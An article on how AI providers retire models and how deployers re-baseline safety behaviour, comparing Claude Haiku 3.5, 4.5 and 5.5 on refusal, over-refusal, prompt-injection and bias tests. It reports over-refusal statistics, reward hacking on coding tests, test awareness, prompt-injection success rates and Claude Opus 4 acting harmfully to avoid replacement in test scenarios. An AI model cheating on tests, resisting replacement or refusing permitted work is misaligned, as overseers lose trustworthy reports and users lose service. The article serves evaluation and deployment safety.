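# Retiring a small language model and setting a new baseline for its safety behaviour

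## How models are retired and what a safety baseline contains

A company retires a language model when it stops serving that model. Most developers who build on the model have no copy of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Their software sends text to the company's servers through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and gets text back. When the company retires the model, these developers have to switch to another, and what they knew about how the old model handled dangerous or abusive requests may not be true of the new one.

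Anthropic released Claude Haiku 3 in March 2024 as the smallest and cheapest of its Claude 3 models. According to its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic notified developers on 19 February 2026 and retired the model sixty days later, on 20 April. From then on, requests for claude-3-haiku-20240307 returned a 404 error, the web's code for a missing page. Anthropic recommended Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement. Changing the model name in the code takes a minute, but checking whether Haiku 4.5 refuses what Haiku 3 refused, and whether the filters around it still catch what they used to, takes much longer, and part of that work has to be done while the old model is still running.

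A safety baseline is the recorded results of a fixed set of safety tests, run on one model version in one setup. Re-baselining means running the same tests on the replacement model and resetting the limits that depend on the results.

### Stages and notice periods

Anthropic divides a model's life into four stages. It fully supports an active model but no longer updates a legacy one. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has announced its retirement date and recommended a replacement. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI has three stages (active, deprecated and shutdown), while Google's *Gemini deprecations* uses two terms, "deprecation" for the announcement and "shutdown" for when the model is switched off. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models and many others through its Azure cloud, has five stages because it adds a preview stage at the start.

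Microsoft closes a deprecated model to new customers. It counts customers by subscription, so a new subscription cannot get the model even if another one in the same organisation already runs it. A safety team that opened its own Azure subscription to compare the old and new models could not use the old one. In Microsoft's API, however, the status field reads "Deprecating" for a deprecated model and "Deprecated" for a retired one.

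| Provider | Shortest notice promised | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | 404 error |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, about 2 weeks for previews | The standard API stops accepting them |
| Google | "Advance notice", with no fixed minimum | They fail, or Google sends them to another model |
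| Microsoft | 60 days, or 30 for previews | 410 error, or an automatic upgrade to another model |

In practice, notice periods can be longer or shorter than these minimums. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 mini but three for GPT-4o mini, which seems inconsistent with its own rule unless GPT-4o mini counts as a specialised variant. Google lists only the earliest possible retirement dates. In June 2026 it listed 16 October for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but on 1 December it stated that the model was not deprecated, according to the copy of Google's notices in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. The same day's notice gave users of Gemini 4 Argon fourteen days before their requests would go to a different model. OpenAI and Microsoft also reserve the right to retire models sooner when safety or compliance requires it.

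Anthropic has cut its minimum notice for retiring a model from six months to sixty days. The late 2024 edition of its *Model Deprecations* promised six months, with an exception of sixty days for the Claude 1 family because of its "limited usage". That edition also named Haiku 3 as the replacement for Claude Instant, an earlier cheap model, whereas the current one names Haiku 4.5 for the same 2024 retirement. A product that followed Anthropic's advice at every step has therefore changed models twice since 2024, and anyone reconstructing its history from the current list would miss the move to Haiku 3.

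For testing, the length of the notice matters less than how long both models are available. Haiku 4.5 had been available since October 2025, so a developer who did not wait for the February notice had about six months to compare it with Haiku 3. Microsoft's customers can have less time. The company sets a retirement date eighteen months after launch and grants no extensions, but it names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before that date, reasoning that an earlier choice might no longer be the best one. Customers who reserve capacity in a particular region may get the replacement there only about 30 days before the retirement date.

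The same model can also have several end dates. In its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft set the retirement of GPT-4.1 mini for 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date of 14 January 2027. Amazon and, for part of its cloud, Google also set their own dates for Claude models. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models (copies that a customer has trained further on its own data) together with the base model, while Microsoft plans to serve fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o mini until October 2027. A team that has lost a model on one platform may therefore be able to rerun its tests on another for a few months, though with different filters around the model.

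### Snapshots and aliases

Developers can call a model by the name of a snapshot or by an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version of the model, usually with a date in its name. For example, claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 refers to the same weights for as long as Anthropic serves it. An alias is a name the provider can redirect to a different version. Anthropic offered aliases such as claude-sonnet-4-5 for its earlier models. In 2025, Anthropic said it typically moved an alias to the newest snapshot within a week of release, and it advised developers to use the dated names in live products.

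A model's name no longer reliably shows whether it refers to a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company's model names carry no date from the 4.6 generation onwards, but each still refers to a fixed snapshot, and an updated model gets a new name. On Azure, whether the model changes depends on a deployment setting. Customers can let a deployment upgrade whenever Microsoft picks a new default version, upgrade only at retirement, or never upgrade, in which case the deployment stops working on the retirement date.

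*Nothing Lasts Forever*, an August 2026 newsletter essay on model deprecation, describes a trade-off between fixed and movable model names. A fixed name forces a migration when the model retires, while a movable name, or alias, lets behaviour change without any event that would prompt anyone to check. That is fair, but developers who use an alias often have to migrate too. For example, OpenAI will shut down the alias gpt-5-mini and the snapshot gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 on the same day.

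Anthropic keeps the weights of a model snapshot constant but can change the systems around them, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each next word. When a stable model starts to behave differently, the company says an update to these systems is the most likely cause. A baseline therefore needs to record the date of each test run as well as the name of the model. For the same reason, results from January are an unreliable comparison for a replacement tested in April, and it is better to test both models in the same week.

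### Why providers withdraw models

Companies usually retire models to free up capacity. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic estimates that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number served, and says it has to retire old models to make room for new ones. On that reasoning, being cheap to run does little to protect a small model from retirement, because it is still one more model to keep online. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, though Haiku 3 lasted just over two years.

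Low use can shorten the retirement process, as it did for Claude 1. A complaint of harm can leave almost no process at all, and the clearest example is Gemma, Google's family of small open models that anyone may download and run. The smallest has 270 million parameters (individual weights), and VentureBeat describes the family as best suited to quick tasks on devices such as phones and laptops. Google also offered Gemma in AI Studio, its website for developers to try out models.

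At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn raised a false story of child abuse that Gemma had generated about the activist Robby Starbuck. In a letter to Google's chief executive the next day, Blackburn (2025) called such output defamatory. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma had also generated a false allegation against her, with links to made-up news articles. On 31 October, two days after the hearing, Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio because people who were not developers had been asking the model factual questions, a use Google said it had never intended. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) covered the story on 3 November. Google did not tell VentureBeat whether projects that people had built with Gemma in AI Studio would be preserved.

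Google had removed Gemma from only one website. Developers could still call it through the API, and downloaded copies still worked. Blackburn made this objection in a second letter, which the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn published on 21 November in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). According to the senator, Google had replied that all language models make things up and that the removal adequately addressed the risk. Blackburn answered that developers had already built the weights into hundreds of applications, which Google could not recall. The senator was right about this, and the same limit applies to any open model. Blackburn also reported that Gemini, Google's main model, made up no allegation when given the same question, and took this as proof that Google could have prevented the harm. Asking each model one question is weak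 evidence for that, because a model can answer the same question differently on another day, but it does show that two models from one company can differ on the request at issue.

### Why small models need their own baseline

"Small" here means a model in a provider's cheapest and fastest tier, or an open model with a few billion parameters or fewer. The definition uses tiers because most providers do not publish model sizes. Companies use small models for bulk work such as sorting incoming mail, answering routine questions in support chats, and screening users' posts for abuse. At high volume, even small changes in error rate matter. If a model handles a million messages a day and its replacement's error rate is half a percentage point higher, the replacement will make 5,000 more errors a day, though none of them may look alarming on its own.

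Often, little else is in place to catch a small model's errors. A developer who chose the model because each call costs almost nothing has a reason not to pay for a second model to check it. Where the small model is itself the moderator, its mistakes directly affect what users see.

### The layers of a baseline

A customer might ask the chat assistant on a household-goods shop's website which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to avoid the mixture, but a few may not. Several things determine what happens next, and changing the model affects each of them differently.

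The first layer is the model's own tendency, learned in training, to answer such a question in full, answer it with a warning, or decline. This tendency is stored in the weights, so it is lost when they are retired.

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the shop places before the customer's message, such as to discuss only products in the catalogue and never to explain how to make anything dangerous. The shop can reuse the prompt word for word, but the new model may follow it more literally or more loosely than the old one did. A prompt that made up for a weakness in the old model may also make the new one refuse too many requests.

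The model works alongside safety classifiers, which are separate models that label messages as harmful or not. A classifier typically gives a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and the shop blocks anything above a threshold, such as 0.7. Suppose the old model answered in two sentences that scored around 0.5. If the new model writes three careful paragraphs that name each chemical, the score may rise to 0.75, and the shop will block a good safety warning even though the classifier hasn't changed. Such a shift in style is quite likely, because *Nothing Lasts Forever* notes that newer models from both Anthropic and OpenAI tend to write longer answers.

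A probe is a small classifier that does a similar job using the language model's internal activity instead of its text. That activity differs between models, so a new model generally needs a new probe. Building one requires access to the internal activity, so only the provider or someone running an open model can do it.

The last layer, the grader, works only during testing. It is a model that marks each answer as safe or unsafe, because tens of thousands of answers are too many for people to read. A different grader may mark the same answer differently, so a team that changes its model and its grader at the same time cannot tell which change moved the score.

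Providers withdraw these outer layers too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for the reusable prompts developers had stored on its servers and for its Evals service, including the graders that ran there. Providers can also remove test settings. Many teams run safety tests at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's answers vary as little as possible. Anthropic's Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature other than the default, and the newest version of its API has dropped the setting for every model. A team with a baseline from Haiku 3 at temperature zero cannot repeat those conditions on Haiku 5.5, the newest model in that tier. To compare the two at the same temperature, the team would have had to run Haiku 3 again at the default setting while that model was still available.

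### Comparing old and new results

Two rates summarise most safety tests. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests that the model either refuses or answers without doing harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The two rates need to be read together, because a model that refused every request would have a harmless response rate of 100% but be useless.

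Rates also conceal movement underneath them. Behavioural drift is any change, for better or worse, in how the same requests fare from one version to the next, and seeing it requires matching the two models' results request by request. Here is an invented example with 1,000 harmful requests:

| | Replacement handles it safely | Replacement does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model handled it safely** | 955 (still safe) | 15 (new failures) |
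| **Old model did not** | 20 (repaired) | 10 (still failing) |

The old model's harmless response rate is 97.0% (955 plus 15 out of 1,000) and the replacement's is 97.5% (955 plus 20). These overall rates don't show that the result changed on 35 requests, including 15 that the old model handled safely and the replacement does not. If those 15 are scattered across topics, they may be largely due to chance, but if 12 of them concern self-harm and the product is a chat service for teenagers, the higher overall rate is not reassuring.

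The same four cells work for harmless requests, with "answered" in place of "handled safely". The cell to watch is the one for requests that the old model answered and the replacement refuses, because customers who make those requests will complain.

A team can work out both rates from totals it recorded years ago, but it needs the old model's result on each request to fill in the four cells. If it kept only the percentage, it has to run the old model again.

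### What is lost at retirement

After 20 April 2026 nobody could do that with Haiku 3 through Anthropic's own API, and other companies' clouds end access on their own schedules. Anthropic lists among the drawbacks of retirement that researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies. Researchers can still run a new grader on saved answers. But once all public access ends, nobody outside Anthropic can put new questions to the model, so they can't test whether a trick discovered later would have worked on Haiku 3.

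Open models don't have this problem. Anyone who downloaded Gemma can run the same tests on the same weights for as long as they keep the file, a benefit of the permanence that Blackburn complained about. OpenAI offers a more limited option. Some developers can arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date through the company's sales team.

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses heavily in-house from now on, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also write a report on each model at deprecation, including an interview with the model about its development and use. One motive is to preserve research access. Another is safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models, including Claude Opus 4, took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that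 a gentler form of retirement will make this less likely. It also thinks models may have interests of their own.

Because Anthropic has promised to keep Haiku 3's weights, it can run the model again. Outside researchers must rely on Anthropic to do so, or to restore public access, which it says it would like to do one day. The promise covers only the weights. It does not mention the classifiers, router and other systems used with the model in 2025, so a revived Haiku 3 might not behave quite as the deployed product did.

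The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, a large model that Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. Anthropic explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it chose this model because many users loved its character and researchers found it unusually interesting. It makes no such commitment for other models, and a cheap model used to sort support tickets would be unlikely to qualify on those grounds.

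## Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced by Haiku 4.5

Anthropic announced on 19 December 2025 that it would withdraw Claude Haiku 3.5, and stopped serving it 62 days later, on 19 February 2026. It recommended Haiku 4.5 as the replacement, as it had for Haiku 3. Customers had about four months from the release of Haiku 4.5 to run both models side by side.

Haiku 3.5 makes a better case study than Haiku 3 because Anthropic published its safety results next to those of its replacement, Haiku 4.5. The results appear in the Haiku 4.5 *System Card* (2025), Anthropic's report on how it tested the new model. The card's refusal tables don't include Haiku 3.

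Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, describes the model as a "drop-in replacement" for Haiku 3.5 and for Sonnet 4, a larger model. Anthropic was more cautious in its migration guide that month, which lists several "breaking changes". Requests that set both the temperature and top_p, a related setting, now fail, and so do calls to older versions of the text-editing and code-running tools. The guide also tells developers to handle a new refusal signal, prepare for answers of up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 8,000, and review their prompts. In a later, shorter guide, Anthropic kept the changes that cause errors and dropped the refusal signal. Code updated with the shorter guide will run, so "drop-in" is reasonable in that sense, but the term doesn't cover how the model handles dangerous questions.

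### Harmful requests

The simplest test sends the model one request that openly breaks Anthropic's usage policy, and an automatic grader marks the answer. In an earlier system card, Anthropic gave the example of asking how to develop ransomware that can spread through a corporate network. Anthropic ran the 2025 tests in English only, according to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the methods the company reused for Haiku 4.5.

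Haiku 3.5 gave a harmless response to 99.72% of these requests and Haiku 4.5 to 99.38%. Anthropic describes this as "no statistically significant difference". Whether that is right depends on which of Haiku 4.5's results are compared, because it has an extended thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and Haiku 3.5 did not.

| Haiku 4.5 results included | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Gap in points |
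|---|---|---|---|
| Default mode only | 99.72% ± 0.20 | 99.40% ± 0.29 | 0.32 ± 0.35 |
| Default and extended thinking | 99.72% ± 0.20 | 99.38% ± 0.21 | 0.34 ± 0.29 |

The last column is calculated from Anthropic's figures. The margin on a gap between two independent results is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For the default mode that is √(0.20² + 0.29²), or about 0.35. The gap of 0.32 is smaller than this, so it could be chance. In the second row the gap is larger than its margin, so the decline is significant by the usual standard.

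This assumes that the ± figures are 95% intervals, meaning ranges that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeats of the test. Anthropic doesn't define them in either card. If they are 95% intervals, margins this narrow at these rates imply about 2,700 harmful requests. That is consistent with the later card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic reports 6,000 handwritten prompts, harmful and harmless together. If the figures were single standard errors, the harmful set would contain only about 700 requests.

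Anthropic seems to apply a stricter rule, under which two results differ only if their intervals do not overlap. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic compared refusal rates of 0.02% ± 0.04 and 0.15% ± 0.10 and called the difference within the margin of error. The gap of 0.13 points is larger than the combined margin of 0.11, but the two intervals overlap slightly. The intervals for Haiku 3.5 and 4.5 also overlap, so by this rule Anthropic's statement holds for both rows of the table. A strict rule helps prevent false claims of improvement, but it also makes it easier to miss a decline in safety when one model replaces another.

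The default-mode row is fairer because it compares like with like. The other row is also less certain than it looks. Its margin of 0.21 treats the two modes as independent evidence, but Anthropic probably ran the same requests in both, and a request the model gets wrong in one mode is likely to go wrong in the other. If the results were perfectly correlated, the margin would stay at 0.29 and the gap would be 0.34 ± 0.35, which is no longer statistically significant.

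The test found no significant difference, but this does not settle whether the two models are equally safe. The share of unsafe answers more than doubled, from 0.28% with Haiku 3.5 to 0.62% with Haiku 4.5. In default mode, with about 2,700 requests, that is roughly 8 unsafe answers from the old model and 16 from the new one. Anthropic reports that the differences were mainly on scientific topics such as biological and radiological weapons, where Haiku 4.5 occasionally gave high-level information as if the user had an academic purpose. This pattern makes a small real change a more likely explanation than chance alone. A team with both models' answers could check by comparing them request by request, but Anthropic published only the rates.

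### Fewer wrongful refusals

The change on harmless requests was far larger. Anthropic asked both models questions that touch on a sensitive subject but break no rule. Haiku 3.5 refused 4.26% of them (± 0.75) and Haiku 4.5 refused 0.02%, or 0.04% in default mode. If this set was about the same size, the old model wrongly refused roughly 115 requests and the new model refused one. For instance, Haiku 3.5 declined to tell parents the common warning signs of radicalisation and to describe health conditions common among survivors of labour trafficking, while Haiku 4.5 answered both questions.

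The refusal rate of 0.02% leaves almost no room for improvement, but it is low partly because the test was easy. Haiku 4.5 refused 6% of a later, harder set of harmless requests that included long justifications. Anthropic runs the test without safety classifiers, so customers may see more refusals than the model alone produces.

Anthropic concludes that Haiku 4.5 became more helpful "without compromising safety". The value of the trade-off depends on the mix of messages a product receives. Suppose a product gets 10,000 messages a day on sensitive subjects and 100 of them are harmful. At the default-mode rates, Haiku 3.5 would wrongly refuse about 420 harmless messages a day and give about two unsafe answers a week. Haiku 4.5 would wrongly refuse about four a day and give about four unsafe answers a week. Most businesses would gladly accept that trade-off, but the two kinds of error differ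 in severity. An unnecessary refusal annoys someone or leaves a worried parent without an answer, while the harm from an unsafe answer ranges from none to very serious. A company selling software to biology laboratories has more reason to worry about the two extra unsafe answers than a company offering a homework helper does.

### Longer conversations

Haiku 4.5 did much better than Haiku 3.5 in conversations where the harmful purpose emerged gradually. Anthropic had a model play the user for up to 15 turns in areas such as biological weapons, romance scams and violent extremism, then graded each conversation against a rubric written for that test case. Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed 5% or less in every area.

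Anthropic reports that when a supposed molecular biologist's questions drifted away from the work first described, Haiku 3.5 more often kept answering as though the introduction still explained them, while Haiku 4.5 more often adjusted its answers. A model that refuses bluntly at the first alarming word can therefore be easier to mislead over ten polite messages, and a baseline of only single requests would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

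Anthropic used only 50 to 100 exchanges for each area and generated ten conversations from each test case, which suggests five to ten distinct scenarios per area. A failure rate of 25% in 50 conversations has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, or more if conversations from the same scenario tend to fail together. The rubrics also recorded only a pass or a fail, not how bad a failure was. A drop from 25% to 5% is large enough to be meaningful despite most of these limitations, but it describes the worst areas, not the average.

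Anthropic's broader claim that Haiku 4.5 is "substantially more aligned" than its predecessor rests mainly on an automated audit, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented situations, played the other roles in them and scored 830 transcripts. Anthropic found large improvements over Haiku 3.5. But in 9% of the transcripts, Haiku 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test, over three times the rate for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic says this lowers its trust in the results. Far-fetched test scenarios may cause the same problem for deployers, which is a good reason to build tests from real messages, with names removed, where possible.

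Anthropic tested the final version of Haiku 4.5 on single requests and in the audit, but used a near-final snapshot for the long conversations, the ambiguous requests discussed next and the tests with tools. The two versions probably differ only slightly, but customers cannot call the snapshot, so they cannot reproduce its results exactly.

### From brief refusals to longer answers

The two models differed most clearly in style on requests in a grey area of the usage policy. Anthropic generated answers to a set of difficult prompts, searched them for patterns with an analysis tool and reviewed the findings. When a message implied self-harm or a crisis, Haiku 3.5 tended to refuse briefly and directly, while Haiku 4.5 more consistently responded with sympathy and named a specific service, such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Haiku 4.5 also often suggested something constructive to write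 instead when asked to draft hateful or threatening speech.

For someone in distress, a longer refusal is better than a flat one, but it leaves more room for mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that the extra detail can occasionally be too specific in sensitive areas, where a more direct refusal would be preferable. In the harmful-request test, for example, Anthropic asked both models how to make a dangerous pathogen. Haiku 3.5 declined in one sentence, while Haiku 4.5 gave extensive warnings and legal restrictions, followed by a theoretical outline. Anthropic judged the outline not nearly detailed enough to do harm, but said it was working on more consistent refusals for such requests.

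Customers of the larger models had seen this change in stages. Anthropic noted more detailed answers to ambiguous requests, and fewer outright refusals, when it moved from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7 and again with the first Claude 4 models. The Haiku line had no release between 3.5 and 4.5, so its customers saw the whole change at once.

### Political and social bias

Longer answers also make it easier to treat two sides differently without refusing either. Anthropic tests for this with pairs of requests, such as one to argue that student loan forgiveness is good economic policy and one to argue that it is bad. It compares the two answers on length, tone, hedging and willingness to engage, and counts a pair as substantially asymmetric if it fails at least three of these criteria or is badly lopsided on any one.

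In default mode, the share of asymmetric pairs fell from 38.7% for Haiku 3.5 to 5.3% for Haiku 4.5. These percentages would fit a set of 75 pairs, with 29 asymmetric for the old model and 4 for the new, so the improvement is well beyond chance. With extended thinking included, Haiku 4.5's figure rises to 10%, which implies nearly 15% in that mode alone if the modes count equally. The 5.3% figure therefore may not apply to deployments that use extended thinking. Anthropic says most of its earlier models did not get worse in that mode. When the answers differed, one side might get flowing prose and the other a short bulleted list, and this happened to both left-leaning and right-leaning positions. On a later and larger test of even-handedness, Anthropic ranked Haiku 4.5 last of five Claude models.

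The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. In one example, the model must say which of two people at a book club, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't give the answer, and the model should say it is unknown rather than guess. In the other version, the text makes the answer clear. Haiku 4.5 got 98.0% of the ambiguous questions right, up from 88.8% for Haiku 3.5, but only 71.2% of the clear ones, down from 76.7%. A company that uses a Haiku model to sort job applications or complaints would want to test, on its own material, how well the model uses the facts it is given.

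### The same instructions have different effects

Results from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, show how much the effect of a system prompt can depend on the model. Anthropic gave each model 49 malicious requests, such as asking for help with malware, and 61 that were harmless or had legitimate uses, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It ran the requests first with no special instructions, then with the existing safety instructions in the system prompt and the file-reading tool, and finally with a revised system prompt.

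| Instructions | Malicious requests refused, Haiku 3.5 | Malicious requests refused, Haiku 4.5 | Legitimate requests allowed, Haiku 3.5 | Legitimate requests allowed, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 69.4% | 82.0% | 88.9% |
| Existing | 77.1% | 96.3% | 59.3% | 81.5% |
| Revised | 79.9% | 99.2% | 66.6% | 87.7% |

Without a system prompt, the two models refused malicious requests at almost the same rate. The existing system prompt raised Haiku 3.5's refusal rate by 7 points and Haiku 4.5's by 27, leaving a 19-point gap that tests without the prompt would have missed. The prompt also made both models refuse more legitimate requests, so Anthropic rewrote it before the launch to reduce those refusals.

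A new model can respond less to instructions than the one it replaces. Anthropic also measured reward hacking, which here means passing a programming test by a trick instead of solving the problem. On a set of tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, Haiku 3.5 cheated 33% of the time and Haiku 4.5 30%. Adding a paragraph that told the model not to cheat and to report unreasonable tasks cut Haiku 3.5's rate to 5%, but Haiku 4.5's only to 23%. On a set of difficult coding problems, Haiku 4.5 cheated 6% of the time and Haiku 3.5 60%, so Haiku 4.5 is the better model overall. But a developer who had relied on such a paragraph would have lost most of its effect by switching.

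The results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, were also mixed. Haiku 4.5 resisted a larger share of attacks hidden in files and command outputs (93.4%, up from 91.6%) but a smaller share of those in simulated email, Slack and shared documents (92.5%, down from 95.5%). The success rate of the second group of attacks rose from 4.5% to 7.5%, which may matter more than any of the refusal results for a product that reads customers' email. Anthropic gives no margins of error for these figures. It accurately describes them as within the range of its previous models, but Haiku 3.5 was at the top of that range.

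### What a deployer has to reset

Filters that detect refusals by searching answers for stock phrases are likely to break first. Many products use them, and they suited Haiku 3.5 because its refusals were short and direct. After the switch, such a filter will show a sharp drop in refusals. Part of the drop is real, since Haiku 4.5 wrongly refuses far less often, but the rest is refusals that the filter misses because the model now offers a helpline or suggests another topic. The filter can also count a useful answer as a refusal because it contains a cautious sentence. To separate these effects, a team can grade saved answers from both models with the same grader, then rewrite the filter to match.

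Starting with the Claude 4 models, a safety classifier can also stop an answer while the API is still sending it, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The API then reports "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The model's own refusals still arrive as ordinary text, so a complete count must include both kinds. Software written for Haiku 3.5 does not handle the new signal and may leave the user with half an answer. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* tells developers to show users their own message and to remove or reword the turn that triggered the refusal, because otherwise the refusals continue. The same page suggests Haiku 4.5 to developers whose requests to Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 are often stopped, because it has "different usage restrictions". That suggests looser filtering, so deployers should not rely on Anthropic's classifiers to catch unsafe answers.

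Escalation rules based on refusals need new triggers. A support service might pass a conversation to a person whenever the model refuses, or review an account after three refusals. In the example of 10,000 sensitive messages a day, Haiku 3.5 would have sent staff roughly 500 conversations, most of them harmless. Haiku 4.5 would send about 100 at most, and fewer if it answers some harmful requests safely without refusing. The smaller queue is an improvement, but an alarm set to go off at 600 refusals would now not go off even if harmful requests rose fivefold. Self-harm conversations need the most care, because if the old model's curt refusal triggered a handover to a person, a kind reply with a phone number may not. The rule should depend on what the user wrote, not on whether the model refused. A service outside the US also has to check which helpline its users are given, since 988 is an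 American number.

Checks on the model's output may have worked only because Haiku 3.5 refused early. If it declined dangerous questions in one sentence, the checks were rarely tested on long answers, and nobody would have learned how well they handled them. Some checks cover only the first few hundred words to save money. Given an answer like the one about the pathogen, such a check would cover the warnings but not the outline, and pass the text. The check now has to cover the whole answer, which can be eight times as long as before, and the team has to set its threshold again using Haiku 4.5's answers. If the product shows text as it arrives, the check also has to run fast enough to block the outline before the user reads it.

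## Claude Haiku 4.5, Haiku 5.5 and a change of tests

Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026 to succeed Haiku 4.5, which had been available for a year. It is withdrawing the old model in stages. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026) reported that Haiku 4.5 would leave the model picker in the Claude apps on 29 October for Free, Pro and Max users. Team and Enterprise customers kept it, as did users of Claude Code and the API. On 3 December Anthropic still listed the model as active on the API.

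Anthropic announced the removal on 15 October, giving individual users two weeks' notice, compared with the 60 days it promises API customers. Its *Release notes* list the launch of Haiku 5.5 but not the removal of Haiku 4.5.

API developers have longer, though perhaps not much longer. Anthropic had said it would not retire Haiku 4.5 before 15 October 2026, and that date has passed. It retired Sonnet 4.5, from the same generation, on 30 November, and will retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Developers can count on only about two more months with Haiku 4.5. Many will move sooner because, for prompts under 100,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5 input costs a tenth as much as Haiku 4.5 input. The new price is $0.10 per million tokens, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*.

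Anthropic kept users' old Haiku 4.5 chats. When a user reopens one and sends a message, Haiku 5.5 writes the reply, working from a history that includes Haiku 4.5's replies. If Haiku 4.5 had already given half of an answer it should have refused, Haiku 5.5 may supply the other half. A test in which one model handles the whole conversation doesn't cover this case. A company that switches models mid-conversation can test for it by cutting saved conversations off at a risky point and having the new model write the next reply.

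### Both models on the same tests

Anthropic (2026) gives results for both models in its Transparency Hub, a collection of short summaries of its system cards. Haiku 5.5 did better on almost everything.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% |
| Permitted security requests assisted | 88.7% | 98.9% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% |
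| Prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% |
| Election conversations handled properly, API | 93% | 99% |
| Election conversations handled properly, claude.ai | 87% | 98% |

For the first two rows, Anthropic used a newer version of its Claude Code test, with 61 requests that break its usage policy and 61 sensitive but permitted ones. Haiku 5.5 refused more of the harmful requests and fewer of the permitted ones, whereas a model that had merely become more cautious would have refused more of both. Anthropic ran each request ten times. If all ten runs of a request always agreed, the repeats would add no information, and the margin of error would be about 15 points. Even then, the 17.7-point gain in refusals of harmful requests would be larger than chance would explain.

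Customers may not see the 98.9% figure in practice, because Anthropic tested the model without the extra safeguards it adds in its products. Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with built-in safeguards against some high-risk cybersecurity requests. They block penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. The safeguards could therefore block a security company's request that the model alone would have helped with. Qualifying professionals can apply to Anthropic for looser restrictions.

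The 112 computer tasks were harmful jobs, such as collecting people's data without permission or spreading harmful content, that the model could carry out by operating a computer in a closed test environment. Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more of them than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which each refused 79.5%, but it still failed to refuse about one in six.

The largest change was in prompt injection. The benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes, measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, that figure would be 1 − (1 − p)^15. On that assumption, 83.2% corresponds to about 11% per attempt and 7.1% to about 0.5%. Attacks on Haiku 5.5 succeeded within 15 attempts 0.2% of the time in coding, but 24.4% of the time when the model operated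 a computer through its screen. Anthropic markets Haiku 5.5 for browser use, so a developer who builds a browsing assistant should plan for a rate closer to 24.4%.

In a separate test, Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models and ran it 200 times in each of 54 scenarios. Against Haiku 4.5, 58% of its attempts succeeded in coding and 19% in computer use. Fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Haiku 5.5. Part of this gap may be because the attacker was trained against models more like Haiku 4.5 than Haiku 5.5. An attacker trained against Haiku 5.5 would probably do better.

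In the first part of its election tests, Anthropic gave the models 300 harmful requests, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote, and 300 legitimate ones. Haiku 5.5 handled every harmful request safely and refused one legitimate request, while Haiku 4.5 refused no legitimate requests. With no failures in 300 requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. The models differed more clearly in the second part, which used longer conversations. Another AI model played a user who tried over several messages to get Claude to break the rules.

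### A decline in weapons conversations

When Anthropic tested the models through the API without a system prompt, Haiku 5.5 did worse than Haiku 4.5 in one area, conversations where a simulated user gradually steered towards help with weapons. Help Net Security does not give the size of the decline. It reports improvements in conversations about influence operations and about tracking and surveillance, so an average over all topics could easily have hidden the decline.

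Even a small decline matters here because Haiku 5.5 has more knowledge. Anthropic treats it as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic runs automated filters to block that kind of help and left its production protections out of the conversation tests, so API users should be safer than the result suggests. But the filters it describes are for chemical and biological weapons, and a developer can't assume they would stop a conversation about firearms or bombs.

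Many developers write a short system prompt about their product and never mention weapons. For them, the test without a system prompt is probably a better guide than one run with Anthropic's long instructions. Anthropic also found remaining weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and it advises API developers to add their own safeguards.

### One model with two over-refusal rates

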